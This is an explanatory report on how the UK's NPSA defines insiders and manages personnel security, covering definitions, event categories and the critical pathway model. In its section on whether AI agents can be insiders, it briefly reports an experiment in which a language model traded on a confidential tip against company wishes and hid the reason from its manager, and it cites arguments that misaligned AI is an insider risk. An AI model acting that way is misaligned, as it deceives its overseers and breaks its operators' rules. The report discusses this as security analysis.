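# How the UK defines insiders and manages personnel security

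## What are the National Protective Security Authority and personnel security?

The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) is the part of MI5, the UK's domestic security service, that advises organisations on protecting their sites and on managing the risk from the people who work for them. Its formal status is National Technical Authority for physical and personnel protective security, which means that the government looks to it for expertise on those two subjects. Protective security is the general term for measures that protect people, information, technology and sites from deliberate harm. Personnel security is the branch that concerns an organisation's own workforce: the policies and measures by which an employer understands and manages the risk that someone with a job, a pass and a password will do it damage. (Personal security, which protects individuals from attack, is a separate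 subject with a confusingly similar name.)

Personnel security includes familiar routines such as checking references, adding confidentiality clauses to contracts and collecting laptops when people leave a job. NPSA combines these routines into one system aimed at serious harms, including terrorism, sabotage and the theft of research for a foreign state.

### From CPNI to NPSA

NPSA's predecessor, the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), began work on 1 February 2007. It was formed by merging the National Infrastructure Security Co-ordination Centre and the National Security Advice Centre, according to *Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI) Website*, The National Archives' catalogue entry for CPNI's archived web pages. The Co-ordination Centre, an interdepartmental body dating from 1999, had worked on the threat of electronic attacks against essential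 services. The Advice Centre was a unit of MI5. CPNI answered to MI5's Director General and operated under the Security Service Act 1989, which gives MI5 its legal basis.

Terrorism dominated the centre's early agenda. MI5's *The rise of the Islamist terrorist threat*, a chapter of the service's own history, places CPNI's creation just after Operation Overt, the 2006 investigation that broke up a plot to put suicide bombers on seven flights from Heathrow. By then, protective security had become an important complement to counter-terrorist operations, because the police and MI5 might not stop every plot and likely targets had to be harder to hit. RUSI's *Protective Security*, an early review from the defence think tank, quotes the former security official Sir David Omand, who in 2008 looked to the new centre to work with industry and government departments to "assess the risk and advise on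 protective security", which is still a fair description of its job.

In 2016 CPNI handed its cyber work to the new National Cyber Security Centre and kept physical and personnel security. On 13 March 2023 the government replaced CPNI with NPSA as part of the Integrated Review Refresh, an update to its foreign and security policy.

The 2023 change responded to a shift in targets beyond critical national infrastructure, which means, roughly, the facilities and systems whose loss would badly disrupt essential services or damage national security. A university laboratory or a young technology company seldom fits that description, but it may hold exactly what a foreign intelligence service wants. The Home Office's *National Protective Security Authority begins work* (2023) gives state-sponsored theft of research and sensitive information as the main reason for a broader remit, and lists tech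 start-ups, events venues and universities among the organisations that NPSA would advise. MI5 had described the methods the year before, with examples from Chinese state espionage: stealing intellectual property, exploiting academic research and approaching people under false pretences on professional networking sites.

CPNI wrote mostly for security professionals in a limited set of industries, but NPSA also writes for people with no security background. MI5's *Protective security* cites two such programmes, Secure Innovation for start-ups and Trusted Research for academics. At its launch, NPSA aimed to reach ten times as many customers by 2025, though meeting that target would not by itself show that the advice works.

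NPSA took over CPNI's responsibilities, remained part of MI5 and kept using CPNI's research under its own name. For example, its guide to managing staff after they are hired lists the Insider Data Collection Study as an NPSA publication, although CPNI produced the study in 2013. NPSA documents may therefore rely on evidence much older than NPSA.

### An adviser without powers of enforcement

NPSA advises private firms but does not regulate them. It works under the statutory authority of the Home Secretary and, in its own account of its partnerships, provides advice on reducing vulnerabilities. A company can follow only part of the guidance without having to answer to NPSA. Any legal duty a firm has to protect something comes from legislation, a sector regulator or a contract. The law can also limit what a firm may do on NPSA's advice, so NPSA tells employers to consult an employment lawyer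 before they change how they manage staff.

According to NPSA's *Contact Us*, each critical infrastructure sector has one or more Lead Government Departments, which are responsible for identifying the sector's critical assets and ensuring that they are protected. NPSA says there are 13 sectors but lists 14, including chemicals, civil nuclear, space, transport and water. The list includes data centres but not AI development, so a company that trains AI models does not count as critical infrastructure merely because of what it makes.

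NPSA describes its core customers as critical national infrastructure, government and "other high risk, sensitive sectors". It delivers most of its advice through its website, alongside face-to-face work with industry. A small company outside the core group will usually read the advice online and apply it without help.

The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) bases its guidance on its own research programme and on MI5's knowledge of current threats. Users have to take some of it on trust, because NPSA is not a public body under the Freedom of Information Act and outsiders cannot use the Act to request the data behind its claims.

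### Who else does what

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the technical authority for cyber security and part of GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency. When it opened in October 2016, its first chief executive, Ciaran Martin, explained in *Making the UK the safest place to live and do business online* that its staff and expertise came from CESG (GCHQ's information assurance arm), the cyber elements of CPNI, CERT-UK (a response team) and the Centre for Cyber Assessment. The NCSC was meant to give businesses and public bodies a single place to turn. It publishes guidance and helps organisations respond to attacks.

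The division between NPSA and the NCSC is clear in principle but much less clear in an actual case. If an employee copies confidential files to a private account, NCSC guidance covers how the network allowed the transfer and whether it kept a record. NPSA guidance covers why the employee had access to the files and whether a manager had noticed anything wrong. The investigation section of NPSA's *Insider Risk Mitigation Framework* therefore refers readers to NCSC advice on handling incidents as well as to NPSA's own guides. An employer that assigns cyber security to its IT department and personnel security to human resources has to coordinate the two when something goes wrong.

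A third technical authority, the UK National Authority for Counter Eavesdropping, protects against hidden microphones and similar technical surveillance. The National Counter Terrorism Security Office, a police unit, works through about 190 advisers in local forces, who help public venues, hazardous sites and infrastructure operators.

Unlike these bodies, United Kingdom Security Vetting (UKSV) investigates named individuals. UKSV's *About us* describes it as the single government provider of national security vetting, the clearance process for sensitive posts, which runs at several levels of depth. UKSV is part of the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of government. An employer cannot simply buy vetting. A sponsor, the organisation entitled to request it, must first identify a requirement for a particular post or contract. A private company with valuable secrets but no government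 work will normally have no such requirement and has to rely on its own pre-employment screening. NPSA writes guidance on how to do that screening but does not carry it out.

Even inside government, the body that vets someone may not be the one that decides whether to employ them. Catherine Little, a senior civil servant, told a House of Commons committee that UKSV carried out the full vetting process for the Foreign Office and then made a recommendation that the department did not have to follow. This arrangement applied to only some departments.

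### Physical, cyber and personnel security

Physical security controls what can reach a place or an object, using measures such as fences, locks, guards, cameras, vehicle barriers and drone defences. Cyber security protects computers, networks and data with measures such as passwords, encryption and traffic monitoring. Personnel security deals with the people an organisation has chosen to let in.

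CPNI's *Reducing Insider Risk* gave personnel security four aims. An employer should reduce the chance of recruiting someone likely to present a security concern, and reduce the chance that an existing employee becomes one. It should also protect its assets against insider activity, investigating suspicions where necessary, and keep all these measures in proportion to the risk. The second aim most distinguishes personnel security from a background check, because it assumes that a person who was trustworthy when hired may not remain so. The last aim limits the others, so a firm that treated every employee as a suspect would not be following the guidance.

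These measures depend on one another. An electronic door lock is a physical measure, but it will keep admitting a former employee until someone in human resources tells the security desk that they have left. A rule that only the finance team may open the payroll system is a cyber measure, and it fails if a manager approves every request for access.

### Threat, vulnerability and impact

Security managers commonly break a risk into three parts. The threat is whoever or whatever might cause harm, including their intention and ability to do so. The vulnerability is the weakness that would let the harm happen. The impact is what the organisation would lose. A risk is serious when a capable threat could exploit a vulnerability and cause a large loss. The risk is negligible if any of the three parts is negligible.

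Suppose a company of forty people keeps an unpublished drug formula on a shared drive. The threat is a foreign competitor that wants the formula, the vulnerability is that all forty employees can open the file, and the impact would be the loss of several years' research. The company can do little about the threat, but it can cut the number of people with access to five and lessen the impact by filing for a patent sooner. Rough estimates are enough for this exercise, because its main product is a list of things the company can change.

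The first step in NPSA's ten-step plan for assessing insider risk is to identify the organisation's assets and systems. In the plan, NPSA also advises employers to review the assessment when the threat changes, for example during heightened political tension. In April 2025, it released a tool for estimating the cost of losing a critical asset.

An outsider who wants the formula from the drug company's shared drive must get through a locked door or a firewall, obtain a working login, find one file among thousands and leave without setting off an alarm. An employee already knows the file's name and can log in and open it, just as they did yesterday. Locks, passwords and alarms are meant to stop unauthorised people, and the employee is authorised to pass all of them. Limiting access to five people reduces the problem but does not remove it, because those five need the formula to do their work.

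The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) now defines an insider broadly, as anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them. Physical and cyber measures can help by recording who opened a file, blocking copying to outside accounts or requiring a second person's approval. But the basic difficulty is that when insiders open files they are entitled to open, the record looks like ordinary work even if they plan to misuse the information. To recognise misuse, someone has to know what the job requires and whether the person's conduct has changed.

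CPNI also argued that as organisations strengthen their physical and cyber defences, recruiting an insider becomes a more attractive way in. NPSA's *Insider Risk Guidance* repeats the point in almost the same words. The argument is plausible, but neither body offers figures to show that attackers have switched to recruiting insiders. It also does not explain insiders who act without an outside recruiter, because of a grievance or for money. CPNI itself noted that staff also cause breaches because they do not know the rules or because pressure of work leads them to break them.

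### The employment lifecycle

Personnel security runs from before someone is hired until after they have left. The employer first assesses what damage a role's access would allow, whoever holds the role. Pre-employment screening then checks a candidate's identity, history and suitability. On joining, the new employee receives access and learns the rules. The longest stage is ongoing personnel security, which includes supervision, support, monitoring and a review of access when someone changes roles. NPSA's *Ongoing Personnel Security guidance* justifies this stage because people's circumstances and attitudes change, slowly or in response to events. If a concern arises, the employer may investigate and, where the facts warrant it, discipline the employee. When someone leaves, the organisation takes back their pass, equipment and accounts, although they still have the knowledge they gained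 in the job.

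## Who counts as an insider, and why did the UK change its definition?

Until May 2023, the official UK definition of an insider was a person who misused, or intended to misuse, their access to an organisation. The definition now covers everyone with authorised access, even if they never misuse it. This changes whom security managers have to consider, and it makes older research on insiders easy to misread.

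### The old definition

CPNI defined an insider as someone who exploited, or had "the intention to exploit", their legitimate access to an employer's assets for unauthorised purposes. This excluded burglars, who had no legitimate access, and clerks who sent a file to the wrong address by mistake, since they were not exploiting their access. The definition covered contractors and business partners as well as staff, whether they joined intending to exploit their access or decided to do so years later. CPNI treated accidents and rule-breaking under work pressure as a related but separate problem, to which its guidance also applied.

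The definition did not mention harm, so a hospital clerk who looked up a neighbour's medical record out of curiosity counted as an insider whether or not anyone was harmed.

CPNI used this definition in the 2009 and 2013 versions of its Insider Data Collection Study, so the study's findings about "insiders" describe people who misused their access or meant to. Applying its percentages to insiders in the present sense would attribute to a whole workforce what CPNI found in a small number of offenders.

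### Four definitions in place of one

NPSA (2023) replaced the single definition with four in a blog post of 22 May, *NPSA Changes to Insider Risk Definitions*:

- An insider is "any person" with "authorised access to or knowledge of" an organisation's resources, or who "previously had" it. Resources include facilities, technology, information, processes and people.
- Insider risk is how likely an organisation is to suffer harm or loss through something an insider does or fails to do, together with the impact.
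- An insider threat is an insider, or a group of them, that "either intends to or is likely to cause harm or loss".
- An insider event is activity by an insider, deliberate or not, that has caused harm or loss or could do so.

The words "previously had" extend the definition to former employees and contractors, with no time limit. The practical reason is that people may still have a working account after they leave, and they nearly always still have the knowledge they gained in the job. An engineer who retired fifteen years ago is therefore still an insider, even if everything they knew is obsolete.

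"Authorised access" separates insiders from intruders. A thief who logs in with a stolen password is an outsider because the access is unauthorised, even if the activity looks like an employee's in the computer logs. Someone with authorised access is still an insider when they go beyond what they were authorised to reach. For example, Edward Snowden, the contractor who took documents from the US National Security Agency in 2013, had highly privileged access and extended it by deceiving colleagues, according to NCSC's *Reducing data exfiltration by malicious insiders*.

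"Or knowledge of" is the loosest phrase in the definition, because it is unclear whether "authorised" applies to knowledge as well as to access. If it applies only to access, a burglar who has watched the loading bay for a week is an insider. NPSA almost certainly does not intend this, since its free online modules, *Insider Risk Mitigation Digital Learning*, describe an insider as someone who could cause damage "because of the access they have". Even if "authorised" applies to both, the phrase adds people such as an architect who drew the plans of a data centre and never went inside, because the architect has authorised knowledge of it.

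The new definition replaces "assets" with "resources", which NPSA's list of examples makes a very broad term. A personal assistant who can get a visitor in to see the chief executive has access to a person, and a payroll clerk who knows which payments need no second signature has knowledge of a process. Either could be useful to a criminal without opening a secret file. The breadth is awkward because the wording could also cover shoppers, who have authorised access to a shop, and bank customers, who have authorised access to the bank's app. Although the wording doesn't require it, a sensible reader will limit the term to the kinds of people NPSA gives as examples of insiders, which are employees, contractors and business partners.

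Three of the new definitions mention harm, which the old one did not, but the new definition of an insider leaves it out. The wording of two of the terms is also slightly inconsistent, because insider risk includes inaction, such as a guard's failure to check a pass, while an insider event is an "activity". NPSA presumably means to count the guard's lapse as an event too, since otherwise a risk could come true without any event occurring.

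### NPSA's three reasons

NPSA's first reason for changing the definition was that risk comes from everyone inside an organisation. Its research indicated that people with legitimate access cause harm by accident as well as on purpose, and it wanted employers to understand that "if you have people, you have risk". This is a good reason to plan for accidents but a weaker one for redefining "insider", because CPNI had already told employers that its guidance applied to careless staff.

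The second reason was that the change matched usage elsewhere. In a rapid literature review, NPSA found that most definitions of an insider rest on access and leave out exploitation or malice. It said that close partners, including the US government, had recently moved the same way. NPSA did not list the definitions it reviewed, so readers cannot check this finding from the announcement. Some academic writing fits the pattern. *VISTA* (Renaud, 2023), a classification of insider threats, starts from employees who cause security breaches "either accidentally or deliberately". But *VISTA* uses "insider threat" in this broad sense, while NPSA reserved the term for a narrower group.

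NPSA's third reason is the most persuasive. CPNI had defined only one term, which did not distinguish the community in which the risk lies from the individuals who become a threat. People used "insider", "insider risk" and "insider threat" interchangeably. If a security director told a board that the company had "four hundred insiders", the old definition implied that four hundred people were a threat. The director probably meant that four hundred people had access, but there was no official term for them.

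*Secure your team*, guidance from New Zealand's security intelligence service (NZSIS), repeats all four new terms almost word for word, but uses "insider act" instead of "insider event". This gives the two countries a common vocabulary. NPSA said in 2023 that it would need to evaluate whether the new terms had made things clearer for employers.

### Where the older sense survives

NPSA promised to bring its existing guidance into line with the 2023 definition, but the work was incomplete. An NPSA-branded edition of *Ongoing Personnel Security* (2014) still defines an insider as someone who exploits their access. NPSA's online modules give the 2023 definition, under which a person becomes an insider by accepting a job. Yet NPSA introduces the first module as a reflection on "the pathway to becoming an insider", a phrase that fits the older definition.

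The guidance on data exfiltration, which NPSA and the NCSC wrote with an information exchange on insiders and IT, handles the problem better. Data exfiltration means getting information out of an organisation without permission. The guidance keeps the old idea but calls it "malicious insider activity", which occurs when anyone with legitimate access exploits their position for unauthorised purposes. It distinguishes this from most insider breaches, which arise from people trying to do their jobs. Its example is a member of staff who needs five long passwords to reach the required systems and writes them on a note under the keyboard. Readers can understand this distinction without having seen the 2023 definitions.

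"Threat" is more confusing, because NPSA guidance published in the same spring as the new definitions uses the word differently. The *Role-based Protective Security Risk Assessment Guidance* (2023) defines a threat as the intent and capability of a hostile actor to take adverse action, such as a terrorist attack or the theft of intellectual property, which is the ordinary meaning in security work. An overworked clerk who is likely to send data to the wrong person is an insider threat under the May definitions but not a threat under this guidance.

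The same guidance defines risk as the likelihood and impact of a hostile action, but gives an email with the wrong attachment as an example of an insider risk. It also quotes the new definition of an insider, then calls people with legitimate access the "workforce" for the rest of the document, which suggests that even NPSA's drafters found it hard to use "insider" neutrally. It would help an employer who uses both documents to settle on one meaning of "threat" first.

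### Six cases under both definitions

| Case | Insider under CPNI's definition? | Insider since May 2023? | Insider threat since May 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer who copies files to sell | Yes | Yes, even before copying anything | Yes |
| An employee who gives a password to a phishing email | No | Yes | Only if further harm is likely |
| A former contractor who kept a working login | Only if they use it or mean to, and only if the access still counts as legitimate | Yes | Only if they intend harm or are likely to cause it |
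| An applicant secretly working for a foreign state | Not until they have access | Not until they have access or inside knowledge | Yes, from the moment they become an insider |
| A cleaner who knows the building's layout | No | Yes | No, unless they intend harm or are likely to cause it |
| An AI agent with staff-level access | No, because it is not a person | No, because it is not a person | No, because a threat must first be an insider |

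The engineer who sells files may want only the money and bear the employer no ill will. If the engineer does not intend harm, they count as an insider threat only because the new definition also covers people who are "likely to" cause it. This question did not arise under CPNI's definition, which depended on whether the purpose was authorised.

The new definition makes the largest practical difference to phishing, in which a fraudster sends a deceptive message to obtain a password or plant malicious software. Under CPNI's definition, an employee deceived this way was not an insider. Now the employee is an insider and the mistake is an unintentional insider event, so it belongs in the same records as theft and sabotage. It is less clear whether the employee is also an insider threat. In its online modules, NPSA mentions people who are tricked or make mistakes when it describes the types of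 insider threat, which suggests a broad reading of "likely". A stricter reading could exclude the employee, because one lapse does not make another probable.

CPNI's old definition might not have covered a former contractor who used a forgotten login, because it is doubtful that the login still gave "legitimate" access after the contract ended. The words "previously had" in the new definition remove that doubt. They also make former contractors insiders even if they handed everything back.

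Both definitions give an odd result for job applicants. Pre-employment screening should stop a foreign agent who applies for a job, but the agent is not yet an insider, and so not an insider threat, while still applying. NZSIS calls people who join in order to exploit their access "seeded" insiders, but this label applies only after they have joined. If the company shows candidates round its laboratory at interview, though, an applicant gains authorised knowledge of a facility and, on a literal reading, becomes an insider before receiving an offer.

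### Does the word still pick anything out?

"Insider" in this sense is a planning term for the people whose access an employer has to manage. It covers everyone on the payroll and groups that employers tend to forget, such as former staff and suppliers' technicians, but excludes hackers, burglars and competitors with no past connection to the organisation.

Under the 2023 definition, the word "insider" no longer identifies wrongdoers. Someone reading "Police have arrested an insider" could once infer something about what the person had done, but under this definition can infer only where they worked. This matters because newspapers, courts and many security professionals still use the word as an accusation. If an employer announces that "all our staff are insiders", some of them will probably feel accused.

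"Insider threat" now covers much of what CPNI meant by "insider", and also includes people who mean no harm but are likely to cause it. However, it can leave out some people who misuse their access. A hospital clerk who reads one neighbour's record has exploited legitimate access for an unauthorised purpose, but may neither intend any loss to the hospital nor be likely to cause one. The new term also applies only to people who still pose a risk. An accountant who stole money five years ago, and has since lost both the access and the inclination to steal, carried out an insider event but is not an insider threat today. "Malicious insider" is a better name for a culprit than either official term.

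### Can anyone judge who is "likely to cause harm"?

Likelihood is a forecast, whereas intention, though hard to prove, is a fact about a person. NPSA sets no threshold for likelihood and no period over which it applies. Such forecasts are also hard to make reliably. In *Ongoing Personnel Security*, NPSA considers it extremely unlikely that any single indicator will reliably identify a potential insider. Clusters of behaviour may justify concern, but even then an innocent explanation remains likely. NZSIS likewise advises that most people who show the recognised warning factors never become insider threats.

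One problem with defining insiders by how likely they are to cause harm is that, when harm is rare, most of the people labelled would never have caused any. In a company of 1,000 people where ten will deliberately do serious harm, an assessment that classifies 90% of the harmful and 90% of the harmless correctly would flag nine of the ten, but also 99 of the other 990. Only one flagged person in twelve would be a real danger. The true figure is probably lower than ten in a thousand, since NPSA and the NCSC describe malicious insider activity as relatively rare, and with fewer real offenders the proportion of false alarms would be even higher.

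"Likely to" is easier to defend when it describes situations rather than individuals. A manager can say with some confidence that a team sharing one administrator password will eventually have an accident, without naming the person who will cause it. Similarly, NPSA's role assessment method has employers rate the likelihood of an insider act from factors such as the organisation's attractiveness as a target, its existing countermeasures, and the workforce's skills and access, none of which requires judging anyone's character.

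The best defence of NPSA's 2023 definition is that an employer can manage access but cannot see who intends to misuse it. Under CPNI's earlier definition, a company could not list its insiders until some of them had acted or revealed their plans. It can compile most of the list under NPSA's definition from its personnel records, supplier contracts and computer accounts, and can then decide who needs less access. Many controls work regardless of motive. NPSA and the NCSC point out that measures against deliberate data theft also reduce accidental breaches and give some protection against outsiders using stolen passwords.

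The defence works for prevention but is weaker once something has gone wrong. A saboteur and an exhausted colleague who deleted the same database need different responses, and treating the colleague like a saboteur is unjust and likely to discourage others from reporting mistakes. NPSA accepts that the strategy must vary with the type of event. The employer therefore has to investigate intention separately, because the term "insider" covers both people.

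### Can an AI system be an insider?

An AI agent is software, usually built on a language model, that carries out tasks through actions such as reading files, sending messages and running code. A company may give an agent the same accounts and permissions as a member of staff. The agent then has authorised access to information and technology, and NPSA's definition excludes it only because it is not a "person".

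Paul Martin, of Coventry University's Protective Security Lab, and Sarah Mercer, of the Alan Turing Institute, want the definition of an insider to cover AI as well as people. In *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk* (2025), they define a human insider as a person who "betrays trust" through conduct that could do harm. An organisation shows trust by giving someone access to things it values, and the insider betrays that trust by exploiting the access or intending to. They argue that the definition also works for AI if "entity" replaces "person". An AI agent can hold access, an outside attacker can manipulate it, and its harmful tendencies can date from before or after its deployment.

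Martin and Mercer start from a definition much closer to CPNI's old one than to NPSA's current one, which makes the substitution harder than it looks. Betrayal normally implies that the person knew the act was wrong. Martin and Mercer cite an experiment in which a language model received a confidential tip about a share, traded on it although the company disapproved, and hid the reason from its manager. A human trader who did this would plainly be an insider. But Martin and Mercer hold that such behaviour does not show deceitful intent, because language models lack consciousness or self-awareness in the human sense. They locate an AI system's intentionality in its design, its instructions, or unplanned behaviour that emerges. An organisation can observe all of these, but it is no longer clear that "betrays" is the right verb for them.

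NPSA's definition could be extended to AI agents more easily, by changing one word. It requires neither betrayal nor intention, its insider events may be unintentional, and its insider threats need only be likely to cause harm. But the changed definition would be too broad, because it would also cover backup programs and door controllers, which have authorised access but which there is no benefit in calling insiders. Kennedy, in *Managing insider risk 'entities' as the route to security convergence*, attributes a possible boundary to Skorich and Manning, who hold that any code with decision-making capability could pose an insider risk, but this would still include a spam filter. It might be more useful to distinguish software that applies fixed rules within a narrow task from software that can choose among many actions to reach a goal, though this would still require judgement.

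Kennedy also credits Renaud and colleagues with the view that advances in AI, machine learning and connected devices have made a human-only classification of insiders outdated. All fourteen security practitioners he interviewed thought AI could become an insider. The AI safety organisation Apollo Research argues in *Misaligned AI as a new insider risk* that AI models' privileged access, combined with their growing ability to act autonomously and against an organisation's wishes, makes the risk from them functionally indistinguishable from the risk from human insiders. This argument avoids the puzzle about betrayal, since a leaked document does the same damage whether a person or an AI leaked it.

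Companies may already be starting to use "insider" to include AI agents. Pogorelec (2026), in *Most companies count AI agents as insiders*, reports a survey of 600 chief information security officers that found insider risk from AI agents at 95% of companies. The survey came from Trellix, a security vendor with a commercial interest in the subject, and is better evidence of how people now use the word "insider" than of how much harm AI agents cause.

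There are decent reasons to keep "person" in the definition. Much of personnel security depends on an employment relationship, and an employer cannot check an AI agent's references, hear its grievance or prosecute it. Martin and Mercer themselves think it is unclear whether AI systems can be accountable in any meaningful sense. Calling an agent an insider could also draw attention away from the manager who gave it too much access. That manager is already an insider, and NPSA's definition of insider risk covers both that decision and a failure to supervise the agent afterwards.

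This indirect route, which looks for a human action or omission behind the harm, covers careless deployment well. It works badly when an attacker has subverted the agent, or when no employee could reasonably have foreseen the agent's harmful behaviour, because there may then be very little human action or omission to find. The best defence of the 2023 definition is that access is what an employer can manage. If that is right, the same reasoning applies to agents. An access review that lists four hundred employees but omits fifty agents with the same permissions is incomplete, whether or not the agents are classed as insiders.

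NPSA had not changed its wording by April 2026, when an archived copy of its online modules still used the words "any person". Its "five principles" guidance, which WaterISAC's *UK National Protective Security Authority* (2026) summarised in March, makes a shared language the first principle. Leaving out AI agents fits the division of work in government, where NPSA deals with people and the NCSC with computer systems. Official advice on agents has come from the cyber side. NCSC-NZ's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), joint guidance that the UK's NCSC co-wrote, treats them as a cyber security matter within an organisation's IT. The agencies advise against giving agents broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems, as Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI* reports, and would ideally limit them to low-risk tasks.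 A company that has given an agent the same access as staff has gone beyond that advice, but would not learn this from NPSA's definition of an insider.

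## What kinds of insider event are there, and how do they develop?

NPSA's term "insider event" covers everything from a misaddressed email to a murder, so employers need some way to divide the subject up. By March 2026 NPSA had published *Setting the foundations: Five principles for a shared approach to insider risk*, which classifies events by type and by the insider's intention, and deals with how to spot a deliberate one developing. WaterISAC, which shares security information among American water utilities, summarises the five principles:

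1. Adopt a shared language for insider risk.
2. Broaden the organisation's understanding of potential insider threats, using categories of common events.
3. Consider the whole "spectrum of intent", from unintentional to intentional activity.
4. Detect the signs of insider risk and de-escalate it.
5. Lay the foundations for effective interventions, chiefly a good security culture and surroundings that limit the opportunities for an event.

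NZSIS's *Secure your team* uses the same principles in the same order, and gives sub-types of event and an example of each kind of intention.

### Five categories of event

In its online modules, NPSA groups insider events into five broad categories:

- Unauthorised disclosure or theft of information includes spying for a state or a competitor, taking designs to a new job and leaking to the press. NPSA's role assessment guidance gives the example of passing a client database to a competitor, but disclosure can also be accidental.
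- Process corruption is the misuse of an organisation's procedures, most often for fraud. A payroll clerk might add an invented employee and collect the salary. NZSIS also includes people who use official authority for personal gain.
- Facilitating unauthorised access means helping an outsider to reach a building, a computer system or a person. A guard might leave a side door open for a thief, or an assistant might arrange for a lobbyist to meet a minister under a false pretext.
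- Sabotage is damage to physical or electronic assets, such as the deletion of a vital database. NZSIS extends it to spreading false information to harm the organisation's reputation.
- Violence covers attacks that an insider commits, or enables someone else to commit, through their access.

Office-based employers probably forget violence more easily than any other category of insider event. CREST's *Ten top tips on insider risk*, a British research centre's digest of Paul Martin's 2024 textbook, points out that insiders, including airline pilots who crashed their own planes, have killed many hundreds of people. When he wrote, Martin knew of nobody who had been killed directly by a cyber attack.

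The list is most useful for prompting organisations to consider threats they might otherwise overlook. A water company that thinks of insiders as data thieves will protect its customer records, but going through the other four categories will make it also consider who can alter the chemical dosing, who approves payments to contractors and who holds keys to the reservoirs. NZSIS recommends a simple threat and risk assessment for each category, so that more effort goes where the risk is higher. It also notes that one event can fall into several categories, as when an employee lets in a saboteur.

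The categories describe accidents less well. NZSIS's sub-types of disclosure are state espionage, corporate espionage, personal theft of intellectual property and unauthorised contact with the media, none of which covers an email sent to the wrong address. Accidental deletion fits just as badly under sabotage, so the employer has to record intention separately.

### The spectrum of intent

NZSIS divides insiders into unwitting, influenced and deliberate, and then into seven narrower types. It says different types need different interventions, but doesn't match a measure to each one. The measures in the table follow from how each type of event develops.

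| Type of insider | NZSIS's example | Measures that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Naive: someone deceives them | Letting in a person with a fake pass | Training in common tricks, and electronic pass readers so that nobody has to judge a pass by eye |
| Poor practice: they break a rule unknowingly | Leaving a door that has not locked properly | A simpler procedure, or a door alarm that sounds until the lock engages |
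| Negligent: they break a rule knowingly but do not set out to harm the organisation | Emailing sensitive work to a personal account to finish it at home | A secure way to work from home, followed by enforcement of the rule |
| Coerced: they act from fear | Acting after a threat to their family | A confidential way to ask for help, and a believable promise of protection |
| Incentivised: they act mainly for personal benefit | Taking money to let someone into a computer system | Limits on access, a second person's approval for risky actions, and help with debt |
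| Self-initiated: they join legitimately and later misuse their access | Deliberately leaking sensitive material | Early attention to grievances, limits on access, and records of its use |
| Seeded: they join in order to exploit their access | Working as an agent whom a foreign state has placed in the organisation | Pre-employment screening, and restricted access for new staff |

NZSIS says that insider acts are more often unintentional than deliberate, although it gives no figures. If so, an employer that spends its whole budget on catching spies neglects the more common problem. NZSIS recommends confidential, non-punitive ways to report concerns, which also make people less likely to hide their mistakes.

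The same reasoning applies to coercion, because a blackmailer's hold over an employee depends partly on what the employee expects to happen if they confess. If the employer is known for dismissing anyone with an embarrassing secret, the employee has a strong reason to comply. An employer can weaken that hold in advance by making it safe to come forward, which computer monitoring cannot do.

Support and good management do little to stop seeded insiders, because they were never loyal to the organisation. These cases seem to be rare, as NPSA attributes only 6% of the cases in the 2013 study to deliberate infiltration. NZSIS's examples of this type include a foreign state co-opting an existing insider, but by its own definitions that person would usually be coerced or incentivised, and screening them when they were hired would have found nothing.

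NZSIS draws the spectrum as a single line, but that line combines at least three questions: whether the person knew they were breaking a rule, whose idea it was, and whether they wanted to do harm. A coerced employee knows what they are doing and may hate doing it. A leaker may believe the disclosure serves the public. The order of the types therefore matters less than what would have stopped each person. People can also change type. For example, someone who starts spying out of conviction may continue for the money.

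### Shaw's critical pathway

For deliberate events, NPSA and NZSIS use the critical pathway, a model that the psychologist Eric Shaw developed in the United States. In *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (2015), Shaw and Sellers describe how personal predispositions, stressors, concerning behaviours and problematic responses by the employer can lead to a hostile act. They drew on research and case reports about spies, leakers, computer saboteurs and people who killed their colleagues. The risk rises as these factors accumulate, roughly in that order. Very few employees experience all of them, and even those who do can leave the pathway if their circumstances improve or their employer handles them well.

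Predispositions are vulnerabilities that people bring to the job. They include psychiatric or medical conditions that affect judgement, difficulty getting on with others, a history of breaking rules, and contacts with hostile groups. Shaw and Sellers cite research on 24 convicted American spies, 20 of whom had difficulties with alcohol. They also report that Robert Hanssen, the FBI agent who spied for Moscow, said police corruption in two generations of his family had lowered his own standards of conduct. Few people with these predispositions commit an insider act.

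Stressors are events that demand effort to adjust to, such as debt, bereavement, a bad appraisal or even a welcome change. Thomas Dolce, a civilian employee of the US Army, did most of his spying during the three years when his wife was dying of cancer, soon after his mother's sudden death. Shaw and Sellers also report that 78% of a group of insiders had experienced at least one negative event at work before they contacted a foreign government, and 92% before they handed over secrets. These percentages are weak evidence that such events contribute to spying, because Shaw and Sellers give no comparison with people who never spied, and the events included a stressful work environment and interpersonal problems, which most loyal employees have also experienced. The figure would also tend to rise between first contact and handover simply because more time had passed.

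Concerning behaviours are the signs that colleagues and managers can see. They range from arguments and lateness to breaches of security rules, unreported foreign travel and unexplained money. Before Chelsea Manning, a US Army analyst, gave a large archive of classified material to WikiLeaks in 2010, the army had reprimanded her for posting a video of the inside of a secure facility on YouTube. Shaw and Sellers report that 80% of offenders in research on attacks involving computer systems had already come to their organisation's attention for concerning behaviour. That is a good reason to train managers, but the other 20% had not come to attention. NZSIS therefore goes beyond this evidence in stating that insider threats "never emerge without some kind of early warning".

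Problematic organisational responses can be too weak or too harsh. Managers may ignore the signs, or never hear of them because privacy rules and departmental boundaries stop information being shared. Colleagues may keep quiet for fear of ruining someone's career. As an example of a harsh response, Shaw and Sellers describe a chief information officer whose company dismissed him for monitoring executives' communications. He hacked the company several years later, and afterwards said his motive was the rude and humiliating way security staff had treated him.

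Shaw and Sellers report that dismissed employees carried out more than 80% of the sabotage incidents in research on critical infrastructure information systems. It is hard to tell from this figure how often dismissal caused the sabotage, since employers tend to dismiss people who are already hostile. The figure still supports closing dismissed employees' accounts before they leave the building.

Insiders usually prepare before they act, for example by doing research, rehearsing, recruiting help or testing what they can access. In research on attacks in the financial sector, the planning was noticeable in 37% of cases, and in 31% someone else, most often a co-worker, knew specific details of what the insider intended. A reporting line might have stopped some of these attacks, but in most cases there was no noticeable planning to report.

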